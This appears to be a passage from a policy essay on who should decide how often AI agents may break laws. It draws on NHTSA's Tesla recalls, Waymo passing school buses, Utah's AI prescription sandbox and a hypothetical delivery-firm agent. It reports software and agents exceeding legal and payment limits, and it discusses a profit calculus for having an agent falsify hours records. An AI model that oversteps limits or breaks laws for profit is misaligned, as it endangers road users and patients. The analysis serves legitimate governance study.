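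Danger was also the only ground on which NHTSA could object, because stop signs are a matter of state law, which the agency doesn't enforce. Tesla and NHTSA are the only participants in the chronology that Tesla filed, so the states that wrote the stop laws apparently had no part in deciding whether software could break them. NHTSA brought the tolerance down to zero by arguing about collisions, and the same powers would have given it little basis for objecting to software that files reports four days late.

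### Violations that nobody wrote down

Tesla recalled the software again in February 2023, this time in 362,758 vehicles, as Fortune (2023) reported. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085*, Tesla conceded that the software could "infringe upon local traffic laws or customs" in four situations: crossing some junctions late in a yellow light, stopping at some stop signs (because of how long the car stood still), adjusting its speed where the limit changed, and driving straight on from a turn-only lane. The speed problem could arise from a setting that let drivers choose how far the car's speed should differ from the limit. Laws and customs also sometimes conflict, and on a road like Interstate 270, software can follow only one of them.

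Tesla still let the car drive through some yellow lights. The rolling-stop recall had removed a threshold, but this recall let Tesla replace one with a better one. In its *Over-the-Air (OTA) recall* notice, Tesla described a "tradeoff framework" for deciding when to stop. The software would estimate how hard the car had to brake, how long it needed to enter and leave the junction, and how far across it would get before the light turned red. Tesla said this should make the car's behaviour "more natural and human-like".

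NHTSA opened a broader investigation in October 2025, covering an estimated 2,882,566 Teslas. The *ODI Resume* (2025) from its Office of Defects Investigation lists 58 reports of traffic violations with the software switched on, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries. Most involved cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. Some cars stopped completely at a red light, then drove into the junction while it was still red. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

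Nothing in the agency's published papers suggests that anyone at Tesla decided to let cars run red lights. Unplanned behavior is harder to remove than a deliberate feature. Tesla's engineers could switch off the rolling stop because they had built it as a separate function with written conditions. A tendency to pull away at some red lights has no such switch, and investigators first have to establish how often it occurs and why. AI developers mostly face this kind of unplanned behavior, since a model's tolerance for late reports may come from thousands of grades that nobody intended as a rule.

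NHTSA's power to demand answers from Tesla, and to penalize it for not giving them, comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense. By December 2025, the regulator had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and four media reports, and it sent the company a long list of questions in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). It asked for a timeline of each incident, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, that included what the software perceived, what it planned to do and what it showed the driver. It also asked for a list of every warning the software gives when it takes an action that may break a traffic law. If Tesla failed to answer, it risked penalties of up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

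Tesla's answers have come slowly. In January 2026, the company told the agency that a keyword search had left 8,313 records to read by hand, at about 300 a day, and NHTSA (2026) extended its deadline by five weeks. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 17 April to finish the incident timelines. In early September 2026, the investigation was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of the process, and had not led to a recall, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese news summary. By contrast, the rolling-stop case took ten days from the first meeting to Tesla's agreement. NHTSA moved another investigation of the software to a more advanced stage in March 2026, but that one concerns driving in poor visibility, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

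Tesla has continued to let customers choose how aggressively their cars drive, and in October 2025 it revived a profile called "Mad Max". EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025) quotes Tesla's release notes: "The more assertive the profile, the higher the max speed." Within a day, people had posted videos of cars going more than 15 miles per hour over the limit. NHTSA asked Tesla for information but also told reporters that the human behind the wheel "is fully responsible" for complying with traffic laws (Claims Journal, 2025).

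NHTSA objected to the rolling-stop function even though the driver had switched it on and was just as responsible for what the car did. In its October investigation, the agency is asking whether the software acts too suddenly for the driver to prevent it, which could reconcile the two positions. On that reasoning, a company can pass responsibility to a supervisor only for violations that the supervisor sees coming. A driver can watch the speedometer climb for a minute, but may have only a second to react when a stationary car sets off through a red light.

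Tesla also runs robotaxis, where no driver can take the blame. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that they speed through active school zones, according to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*. The agency estimates that the petition concerns about 1,000 vehicles. The evidence so far is three social media videos and four incidents, with no crashes. NHTSA must still grant or deny the petition within 120 days of receiving it, by about 21 January 2027. Someone with no contract with Tesla can therefore make a public body consider the company's threshold, but can't make it change that threshold.

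### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless taxi run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, did not stay stopped for one. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, this incident led to the federal investigation that opened in October.

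Far more violations came to light in Austin, Texas, because the school buses there carry cameras. The school district counted 19 since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, in a letter that NHTSA published in its case file. One car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

Waymo does not appear to have chosen to let its cars illegally pass stopped school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said its cars would stop for a bus, or start to, and then move off before the driver had turned off the lights or pulled in the stop arm. Waymo may well have intended to tolerate no violations of this law, but what the software allowed in practice depended on how it handled a bus that stayed stopped, and only cameras on the buses revealed this.

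Waymo installed new software between 5 and 17 November, according to The Washington Times (2025). It told the school district in a letter on 5 November that updates were in place, but five of the 19 violations happened after that letter. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused and said that its cars now handled such situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

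On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. All of them had received the new software by 17 November, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025), so the recall recorded an earlier repair and did not change how any car drove. By 20 January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations, including one on 12 January, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026). On 23 January the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal body that investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry into the 12 January incident and others in Austin. It intends to recommend ways of preventing more.

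Waymo's claim about human drivers could still be true. People also drive past stopped school buses, and the district's figures don't include the many times a Waymo car must have waited properly. But the law requires every driver to stop every time, and no driver can excuse a violation by pointing out that other people commit more. Waymo set its own threshold when it treated better-than-human performance as good enough to stay on the road. The school district had documented the violations and made a specific request on behalf of the children who ride its buses, but it could not make Waymo comply. Education Week (2026) reports that schools in Atlanta had made the same request.

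### Who gets the ticket?

Police normally give a traffic ticket to the driver. That still works for a Tesla with someone at the wheel, but not for a driverless taxi. Texas addressed this with a 2017 law that treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law. In California, officers could leave a parking ticket on a driverless car, but when one made an illegal turn, they had no driver to cite.

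California enacted Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024, and it took effect in July 2026. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company responsible for the car. The Department of Motor Vehicles receives the notice, which is not itself a fine, and can restrict or suspend the company's permits.

Fines and notices give a company different reasons to change its software. The delivery firm could treat parking fines as a business expense and keep stopping illegally as long as the stops saved more than the fines cost. A notice can lead to the loss of a permit, which a company can't budget for in the same way. But that risk depends on which notices the department acts on. If it ignores notices about brief illegal stops and acts on those about red lights, it too will have set a violation threshold, and companies will learn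 that threshold by watching which notices have consequences.

### Britain put the question to the public

American regulators mostly look for defects in vehicles already in use, so, as Digital Trends observes, some risks become visible only on the road. In Britain, the question of which rules an automated car might break came up publicly before the country had a licensing system for such cars. In a 2018 consultation, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, asked whether an automated car should ever mount the pavement, for instance to let an emergency vehicle through. They also asked whether it might exceed the speed limit within the tolerance that human drivers enjoy, or edge forward through pedestrians who block its way.

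In their 2022 final report, the Commissions recommended that the Secretary of State for Transport publish a national safety standard that includes a comparison with the harm caused by human drivers. They considered how safe is safe enough to be a political question. In the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Parliament left that decision to the Secretary of State.

The Act allows the government to authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without human control. A vehicle counts as travelling "legally" if it does so with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". Parliament therefore accepted some risk of infractions but set no numerical limit. The minister must set out the guiding standard in a Statement of Safety Principles, which must aim for a level of safety at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers". The minister must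 first consult groups that represent the industry, road users and the cause of road safety, and either House of Parliament can reject the statement.

Each authorised vehicle also has a company responsible for how it drives, and the government can fine that company or withdraw the authorisation. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself.

This is a clear improvement on Tesla's menu in authorisation and publicity. Elected politicians have to approve the principles openly, and a cyclist can lobby them before the cars arrive. The principles still leave many decisions to engineers. A careful and competent driver might well do 32 miles per hour in a 30 zone without noticing, so the "careful and competent" standard does not settle whether software may do it on purpose. It also does not specify how many seconds a car should wait before mounting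 the pavement for an ambulance. The companies will have to propose answers, as the 52 programmers did when they automated a speed limit, but an official can examine those answers before authorising the car.

### From the road to the office

Only part of this experience applies to the delivery firm's agent, which files reports rather than drives. But a developer that hosts its own model could update every customer's agent at once to remove a tolerance for late filings, much as Tesla removed the rolling stop. Waymo's difficulties suggest that someone other than the developer should then check whether the agents have stopped filing late.

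NHTSA's question about whether Tesla's warnings give drivers enough notice to step in also applies to the dispatcher. Suppose he approves the agent's route plan each morning with one click, and the plan contains forty illegal stops. The firm will want to say that he was in charge. That is fair only if the agent pointed out the stops and left him time to change them.

Office work is much harder to monitor than traffic. Bus cameras recorded Waymo's violations, and passers-by can film a speeding car. When an agent accepts a false correction to a driver's hours, the only record may be in the delivery firm's own files, which the firm has a strong incentive not to disclose. A regulator would need a right to inspect the agent's logs.

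Traffic violations also tend to matter because somebody might get hurt. That risk gave NHTSA its legal authority over the rolling stop, and it lets companies and critics use a common measure, crashes and injuries per mile. The altered hours records would fit this pattern. But the harm from a late report, a copied file or an underpaid tax is more spread out and much harder to compare, so two reasonable regulators could disagree widely about how serious it is.

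Finally, NHTSA specialises in vehicles and can investigate any car model sold in the country. An office agent might deal with drivers' hours, payroll tax, customer data and import rules, each overseen by a different agency, and no agency would be responsible for the general tolerance for violations that the developer had trained into the model. Tesla's rolling stop lasted fifteen months before the company agreed to remove it, even though there was one specialist regulator, customers could read about the feature in a menu, and anyone at the junction could see the violation.

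## Can regulators set the thresholds in advance?

NHTSA objected to Tesla's rolling stop more than a year after the software reached customers. But many agencies can answer a company's questions before it acts. If the transport agency told the delivery firm how late a report could be before the agency would take action, the officials responsible for the reporting law would be setting the threshold. Regulators have four main instruments for giving such answers, which protect a company to different degrees and against different people.

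### Four instruments

An advisory opinion is an agency's answer on whether planned conduct would break the law. Anyone planning a specific activity can describe it in writing to the US Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, and ask for an opinion. The commission publishes the request, takes public comments and has 60 days to reply. If it approves the activity, nobody can penalise the requester under campaign finance law for acting on the opinion in good faith. The same protection covers anyone else whose activity is the same in every material respect.

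In a no-action letter, agency staff state that they will not recommend enforcement against the conduct the letter describes. Staff can write one without deciding whether the conduct is legal, so these letters suit new products and cases where the law is unclear. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, issued its first in 2017 to Upstart, an online lender.

A safe harbor is a legal rule that protects those who meet stated conditions from some or all liability. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending, contains one. A lender that follows an official interpretation of the law in good faith is not liable under the Act, even if a court later finds the interpretation wrong. The lender doesn't need to ask anyone first, but it has to show that it followed the interpretation.

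In a sandbox, a regulator waives specific rules for one company for a limited time, in return for safeguards and data. Utah used one to let an AI system renew prescriptions.

| | Advisory opinion (election commission) | No-action letter (Upstart, 2017) | Safe harbor (lending law) | Sandbox (Utah) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Anyone planning a specific activity | One company | Nobody has to | One company |
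| Facts disclosed | A full written description | An application, then regular data | None until there is a dispute | A safety plan, then monthly reports |
| Who signs | At least four of six commissioners | Agency staff | The legislature, plus the agency that issues the interpretation | The state's AI office and licensing division |
| Whom it binds | The commission and the courts | Nobody, formally | The agency, private plaintiffs and the courts | The licensing division |
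| Who can still act | Enforcers of other laws | The agency itself, other agencies, states and borrowers | Enforcers of other laws | Harmed patients, other state bodies, federal agencies |
| What is public | Request and opinion | The letter | The statute and the interpretation | The agreement, though the application is a protected record |
| How it ends | A new opinion or a change in the law | Expiry or withdrawal | Amendment, for later conduct only | Expiry, or notice from either side |

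In the delivery firm's case, the city makes the parking rules, so an assurance from the transport agency would not cover 10,000 stops a day in no-parking zones. A developer that sells the same agent across the country would need assurances from hundreds of offices, and some would probably refuse.

### When an official's word is a defense

Even an informal assurance sometimes protects the person who relied on it. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), a state commission investigating communism told witnesses that they could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. The commission was wrong, because an Ohio statute gave such witnesses immunity, which removed the privilege. Ohio then prosecuted the witnesses for refusing to answer. The US Supreme Court held that a state can't convict people for using a privilege that its own officials had told them they had.

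*United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973) extended this to published rules. The government prosecuted the company under an 1899 statute for discharging industrial waste into a river without a permit. For decades, the Army Corps of Engineers had read the statute to ban only discharges that obstruct navigation. The Supreme Court read it more broadly, but held that the company was entitled to show that the Corps's regulations had misled it.

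The defense applies only if the assurance came from officials responsible for the law in question and the defendant reasonably relied on it. A developer's model specification doesn't qualify, and neither does an agent's prediction that the transport agency won't object. A letter addressed to the developer may not protect the delivery firm, whereas a published regulation is addressed to everyone. Both cases were also criminal prosecutions by a government, so neither would stop the family in the car from suing the delivery firm after a crash.

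The firm would also have to tell the agency the truth. If the firm asked about reports that are "occasionally" late, and its agent then scheduled a four-day delay every week, the agency's answer would not cover what the agent did.

### Upstart's no-action letters

Upstart used an automated model to decide who got an unsecured loan and at what price. The model relied partly on AI techniques and on data lenders don't traditionally use. Such a model can unintentionally disadvantage a protected group, and Upstart wanted to know whether the CFPB would treat that as illegal discrimination.

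The CFPB finalised its policy on no-action letters in February 2016, according to National Law Review's *CFPB issues its first no-action letter*. A company could apply if its product offered consumers a substantial benefit and how the law would apply to it was very uncertain, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Issues No-Action Letter To Upstart Network*. Venable's *CFPB's First No-Action Letter Addresses Alternative Data Underwriting* (2017) describes the letters as informal, non-binding and reserved for exceptional cases. The letters could not cover the ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. Bureau staff issued Upstart's letter in September 2017, according to regreport.info's *‘No action’ letter seeks info about ‘alternative data’ in lending applications* (2017). In return, Upstart had to report regularly to the CFPB on its lending and compliance.

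In 2019 the bureau published results from Upstart's own comparison of its model with a traditional one. Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants than the traditional model would have, at average interest rates 16 percent lower. The company's tests found no gaps for minority, female or older applicants large enough to require further analysis under its compliance plan. So the plan also set a threshold for how much disparity the company could leave unexamined.

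The bureau made a firmer promise in its second letter, dated 30 November 2020 and meant to last 36 months. While the letter was in force, the bureau would bring no supervisory or enforcement action against Upstart for discrimination under the lending law, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022). Upstart had to notify the bureau before making significant changes to the model. On 13 April 2022, it told the bureau that it wanted to add many new variables, and the bureau said it needed time to evaluate them. Upstart asked to be released from the letter so that it could change the model without further review, according to regreport.info's *Bureau terminates lending firm’s ‘no action letter’ over fair lending laws* (2022). The bureau announced the termination on 8 June, eight weeks after the notice.

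Upstart gave up almost eighteen more months of protection, evidently because it preferred to be free to update its model. The experiment was large by then, as Upstart's partner banks had made 1.3 million loans in 2021, worth $11.8 billion. An assurance about software covers the version that the agency examined. A developer that retrains a general-purpose agent every few months would face the same choice with each new version, unless the agency had approved a rule for the agent's behaviour instead of the model.

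### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and allowed it to relax state rules for supervised trials. To do so, the office must work with the agency that regulates the industry, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* page. Its best-known trial was with Doctronic, which runs an online AI health assistant. For that trial, the agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces the rules on who may practise medicine.

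The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms. Despite the word "draft" in its title, all three parties signed it in October 2025. It runs for twelve months and can be extended once, by up to twelve more. A patient proves his identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The system compares the photograph with Surescripts, a record of prescriptions, and asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

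The licensing division promised not to enforce specified licensing and telehealth rules against Doctronic for these renewals, as long as the company kept to the agreement. It made a similar promise to physicians whose names appear on prescriptions the system renews. Injured patients and other parts of the state government can still sue, and privacy law applies in full. The office can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

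Utah could not waive federal law. Neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Zach Boyd, the director of Utah's AI office, told Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* that his approach was to "just take care of our side". Doctronic's only protection against federal enforcement is therefore the agency's signal, which is weaker than a no-action letter.

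Physician review shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician checks each renewal afterwards. After that, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The list contains about 190 drugs, so the first phase would cover little more than one patient per drug on average. Becker's Hospital Review reports a much stricter requirement, that physicians review 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The agreement requires the reviewing physicians to hold a licence, but not to be independent of Doctronic.

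TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports five months of results. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The system referred the remaining 28 percent of cases to a physician, who considered about a third of these referrals overcautious.

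Out of 1,000 requests, then, the system would recommend 720 renewals, and a physician would want to know more before approving about 65 of them. During the first phase, the physician can hold those 65 back. If nothing improved before the third phase, a 10 percent sample would include six or seven of them, and the patients would already have the drugs. The 65 patients would not necessarily come to harm. In an early update on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy rated the reported disagreements between no risk and "minor-to-moderate risk" and said it knew of no serious safety incidents. It also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

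The agreement uses how often physicians and the system agree as a benchmark for moving on, but it doesn't specify a passing rate. Someone at the office will have to decide whether 91 percent is good enough, and that decision will do more to set the threshold than most of the published text.

### The doctors who heard about it afterwards

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to ask for the program's immediate suspension. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. They also argued that each refill needs a fresh clinical decision, because patients can otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

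The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a physician still checked every renewal, and that the board's role was advisory. A footnote suggests that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. Officials did invite the board to review the trial's data and comment on future proposals.

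Two weeks later, the office published its reasoning on one of the critics' main complaints, that the system could renew a drug without seeing the patient's health record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes that records are most useful in managing chronic disease, which is the purpose of the trial. But it cites an estimate that 22.1 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement to check records might exclude many of the people who would benefit most. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to a clinician, and document why any patients refuse.

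The memorandum's reasons are public, so a critic can check them. For instance, the office defends its lenient choice partly by saying that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But a few pages later, it proposes laboratory tests for patients taking several drugs on the list, including two blood thinners and a diuretic.

The office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, after members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. Clinical experts had reviewed the list before launch and left flecainide on it. The office noticed that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Because a renewal cost $4, the cap would nearly always be $200. The state had preserved patients' right to sue, but the company's standard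 terms, if enforced, would take most of it away. The office asked Doctronic to delete the disclaimer and lift the cap for renewals.

By November 2026, Utah had kept the program but dropped two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The state had also approved Nolla Health, whose software can start patients on any of eight acne creams and gels. Nolla met with the licensing board before its approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee reviews of its prescriptions. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state is also bringing in outside evaluators. The board didn't get the suspension it asked for, but its complaint seems to have changed how Utah handles later applicants.

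Other sandboxes set different limits. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows its sandbox plan and, in good faith, the authority's guidance faces no administrative fines under the Act, though it must still pay for damage to third parties. It is also protected from fines under another law, such as data protection law, only if the authority for that law helped supervise the trial and gave guidance. Texas opened a sandbox in 2026 that can run for up to 36 months. State agencies and the attorney general may not punish a participant for breaking a rule that the program has waived, but the program can't waive the state's outright bans, such as the one on AI designed to encourage self-harm.

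### Why regulators have a good claim

Utah's AI office gets its authority to grant exceptions from a statute, which the state legislature can amend or repeal if it dislikes the results. The office's exceptions therefore keep some of the law's legitimacy. A developer's own exceptions lack that legitimacy, because a developer such as OpenAI gets its authority to set a threshold from contracts.

Regulators also know their subject. The transport agency has seen thousands of late reports and can tell which ones tend to conceal tired drivers, while a developer's graders have probably seen none.

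Regulators also have a practical reason to decide early. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that AI systems are so opaque and widespread that monitoring them may be too expensive for regulators. An agency that can't check millions of actions afterwards can still decide beforehand what the agents should refuse.

### Four objections

The applicant supplies most of the facts. Doctronic supported its proposal with a study in which its system's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2 percent of 500 cases. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study, and the cases came from urgent care, where patients arrive with new complaints. Renewing a heart drug for someone who has taken it for years is a different task. Utah required the company to prove itself under supervision, with monthly reports and physician review. That is reasonable if the reviewers are independent and the agency can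 look at the raw records. The equivalent for the delivery firm's agent would be access to its logs.

Outsiders often learn about an approval too late to influence it, as Utah's medical board did, and patients had even less say than the board. Advance approval doesn't have to work this way. The election commission publishes each request before answering it, so opponents can point out facts the applicant left out. A transport agency could do the same with a question about late reports, and would probably hear from drivers' unions and road safety groups. Publishing requests slows the process, and companies may be reluctant to reveal a product before launch.

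Asking also costs money. A haulier with three vans lacks the lawyers, data and patience that Upstart and Doctronic had to negotiate with an agency. If only large firms ask, the answers will fit their circumstances. The election commission's rule helps because anyone in materially the same position can rely on an opinion that somebody else paid lawyers to obtain. The EU lets small companies use its sandboxes for free in most cases. Under both measures, the first applicant still has an advantage because it chooses which facts the agency considers.

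Finally, case-by-case answers are too slow. If the delivery firm's agent met five new legal questions a day and an agency took 60 days to answer each one, another 300 questions would come up before the first answer arrived. Upstart was unwilling to wait even for a decision on one set of changes to one model.

A rule for a whole class of cases solves much of this problem. Utah already has one for prescriptions, as the state's memorandum notes. Any pharmacist there may dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug that the patient already takes, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission. The regulator decided once how much risk to accept, and pharmacists apply the rule thousands of times without needing individual agreements. For AI systems, Utah instead has separate agreements with Doctronic and August AI, which do much the same job. Holland &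 Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes August AI's system as renewing existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, after a check against Surescripts. If both trials go well, the sensible next step is a single rule for all such systems.

A class-wide rule can also make a hard decision unnecessary. In the delivery firm's log correction, the agent had to decide whether a 15 percent chance that the driver was lying was too high. American rules on electronic driving logs require anyone who edits an entry to explain the change, and the device keeps the original. An agent that follows this procedure can record the driver's correction without vouching for it, and an inspector can later compare the two versions.

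Agencies could publish their answers as worked examples, each giving the facts, the correct action and the reason. Developers already teach models with examples of this kind, so they could train on some of an agency's examples and test on the rest. New questions would still come up that no rule or example covers, and for those the agent needs a default, such as asking a person at the firm or refusing until someone has checked.

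### The TikTok letters

An official who can promise not to enforce a law can use such promises to suspend it in effect. In 2024, Congress prohibited companies from distributing or hosting TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, and it took effect two days later. The law allowed the president one extension of up to 90 days if a sale was well under way. On 20 January, President Trump instead ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he extended the pause several times.

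The department told Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and other companies in letters that they had not broken the law and would incur no liability by serving TikTok. In some letters it also irrevocably gave up any claims the United States might have had against them. Those claims could have been very large, because the law allows penalties of up to $5,000 per user. The letters became public only in July 2025, after a request under the Freedom of Information Act.

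This goes well beyond what the CFPB did for Upstart. It was unclear whether Upstart's model broke the lending law, every other lender still had to obey that law, and borrowers could sue. The TikTok law plainly covered app stores and hosting companies. It was supposed to work through the companies that received the letters, and Congress let only the attorney general seek its penalties, so the law had no effect in practice once the attorney general declined to seek them.

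English kings once claimed two powers of this kind, to suspend a statute entirely and to dispense with it for a particular person. James II used the dispensing power to let Catholics hold military office despite a statute that barred them, and a court upheld this in 1686. After his overthrow, the Bill of Rights of 1689 declared it illegal to suspend laws "without consent of Parliament", and condemned the dispensing power as James had used it. The US Supreme Court took a similar view in *Kendall v. United States* (1838), rejecting the argument that the president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed lets him forbid their execution.

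Utah's agreement with Doctronic looks rather like a royal dispensation because it exempts one named company from a licensing statute, but it has the legislature's consent. Utah's lawmakers created the exemption program, limited how long an exemption can last and can abolish the program. Congress had also provided an exception to the TikTok law, but the president did not use it. The Justice Department argued that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with his constitutional responsibility for national security and foreign affairs. If that argument were sufficient, a president could set aside many statutes by letter.

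Ordinary non-enforcement becomes suspension when officials use it to free everyone from a clear legal duty without the legislature's permission. Some cases will be borderline, such as an understaffed agency that ignores late reports for years. Few people would call that a constitutional crisis, but the agency doesn't tell firms that late reports are legal, and it can start enforcing the deadline at any time.

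The letters also give the companies less legal protection than they appear to. A later attorney general might try to revive the claims. The companies would then cite *Raley*, but they would have to explain why it was reasonable to rely on an assurance that contradicted a statute the Supreme Court had just upheld.

An AI agent's threshold could use either the chance that an act is illegal or the chance that it will be penalised, and these can differ widely. An agent asked to put TikTok in an app store in March 2025 could have estimated a very high chance that this broke the law and almost no chance of a penalty. If agents' thresholds used the chance of a penalty, the Justice Department could have changed how all of them behaved by sending a few letters saying it would not enforce the law. Agents should use the chance that the act is illegal, and accept an official exception only where a legislature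 has allowed officials to make one.

### The five tests at the delivery firm

Suppose the transport agency proposes that an AI agent may file a report up to five days late if it files as soon as it can, marks the report as late and does not alter any record of driving hours. A statute gives the agency power over reporting deadlines, so it is authorized to decide this, but not to decide anything about parking.

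The agency can easily publish a rule of this kind, but firms will treat the fifth day as the new deadline. The agency can limit that by allowing each firm only a few late reports a year.

Families on the road could object before the rule took effect if the agency invited comments, as the election commission does. Afterwards they would need a way to reopen the question, such as a right to petition the agency with evidence that exhausted drivers were going undetected because reports were late. In Utah, users can complain to the AI office, and doctors got the list of drugs changed. But the office was free to reject the board's main request, and it did so.

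The agency doesn't profit from late reports, so it is more independent than the delivery firm or the developer. But it could come to side with the companies it deals with every week. Utah's office must both protect the public and foster innovation, and those aims can conflict. The available evidence doesn't show capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, since the office tightened Doctronic's terms in response to critics. It would still be safer for one body to promote the technology and another to grant the exceptions. Even that separation may not be enough when the government itself deploys the agent.

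Regulators fall short on competence, mostly because they act too slowly and each agency knows only its own field. The transport agency can write a good rule for late reports and a procedure for correcting logs, but it can't tell the agent what to do when, at the same time, a report is due, a driver disputes his hours, and the only free space outside the customer's door is a no-parking zone.

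## Should the company using the agent decide through its compliance officers?

Unlike a transport agency, the delivery firm has people who know the route, the customer and the paperwork. Many companies also employ a compliance officer to keep them within the law. She turns statutes into procedures, trains staff, checks their compliance, and reports problems to senior managers or the board. If the firm sets its agent's violation threshold, she is the obvious person to do it.

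### How a compliance office would set a threshold

The compliance officer would probably begin with a written risk limit. It might allow the agent to file reports up to five days late and plan up to 20 stops a day in no-parking zones, but forbid it to alter any record of driving hours.

She can write the limit into the system prompt, the standing instructions a deployer gives the model before any task. She can also configure the software to block some actions, for instance by letting the agent read the hours records but not edit them. Kolt and colleagues list probabilistic specifications and formal guarantees as two levels of assurance that an AI system will comply with the law. An instruction makes compliance only probable, because the model may ignore it. Blocking comes closer to a guarantee, since an agent that can't edit the records can't falsify them, however the dispatcher words his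 request.

The block also prevents honest corrections, so the agent has to escalate those to a person. If the agent asked about just 1 percent of the 10,000 daily stops, someone would have to answer 100 questions, which would take a full working day at five minutes each.

Finally, the compliance officer needs logs of what the agent did and why. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) warns that monitoring and incentives, the usual ways of controlling someone who acts on your behalf, may not work on AI agents that act at superhuman speed and make decisions nobody can interpret. No compliance officer could read 10,000 log entries a day, so she would have to check samples or have other software search them.

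She has to limit totals as well as single actions. In one experiment in *EAIR* (2026), a study of companies that run several AI agents together, the agents dealt with a simulated customer who contacted the company five times in a quarter. An agent could approve a payment of up to $20 by itself, and the company capped payments at $40 for the quarter. The agents, which ran on ten models, broke the cap in 48 of 60 runs. In 47 of those, several agents had each made payments that the rules allowed. The delivery firm's limit of 20 stops would fail the same way if the agent planned each van's route separately and nothing kept a running total.

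### When breaking the law pays

The compliance officer still needs a reason to write 20 stops rather than none or 10,000. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel offered one in a 1982 article in the *Michigan Law Review*. They argued that managers have no ethical duty to obey economic regulations merely because the regulations exist. They reasoned that the penalty shows how much the legislature wants firms to sacrifice to comply, so managers "not only may but also should violate the rules when it is profitable". They excluded violence and other acts that people consider wrong in themselves.

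A violation is profitable for the firm when its gain g is greater than p × F, where F is the fine and p is the chance of being fined. The figures below are invented, except for the roughly $13 million at which the US Department of Transportation values a life. The estimate of harm from altered records is based on the assumption that a driver who exceeds his permitted hours has an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone.

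| | One illegal parking stop | One altered hours record |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the firm | $3 | $300 |
| Chance of a fine | 1% | 0.5% |
| Fine | $100 | $10,000 |
| Expected fine | $1 | $50 |
| Firm's expected profit | $2 | $250 |
| Expected harm to other people | $1 | $1,300 |

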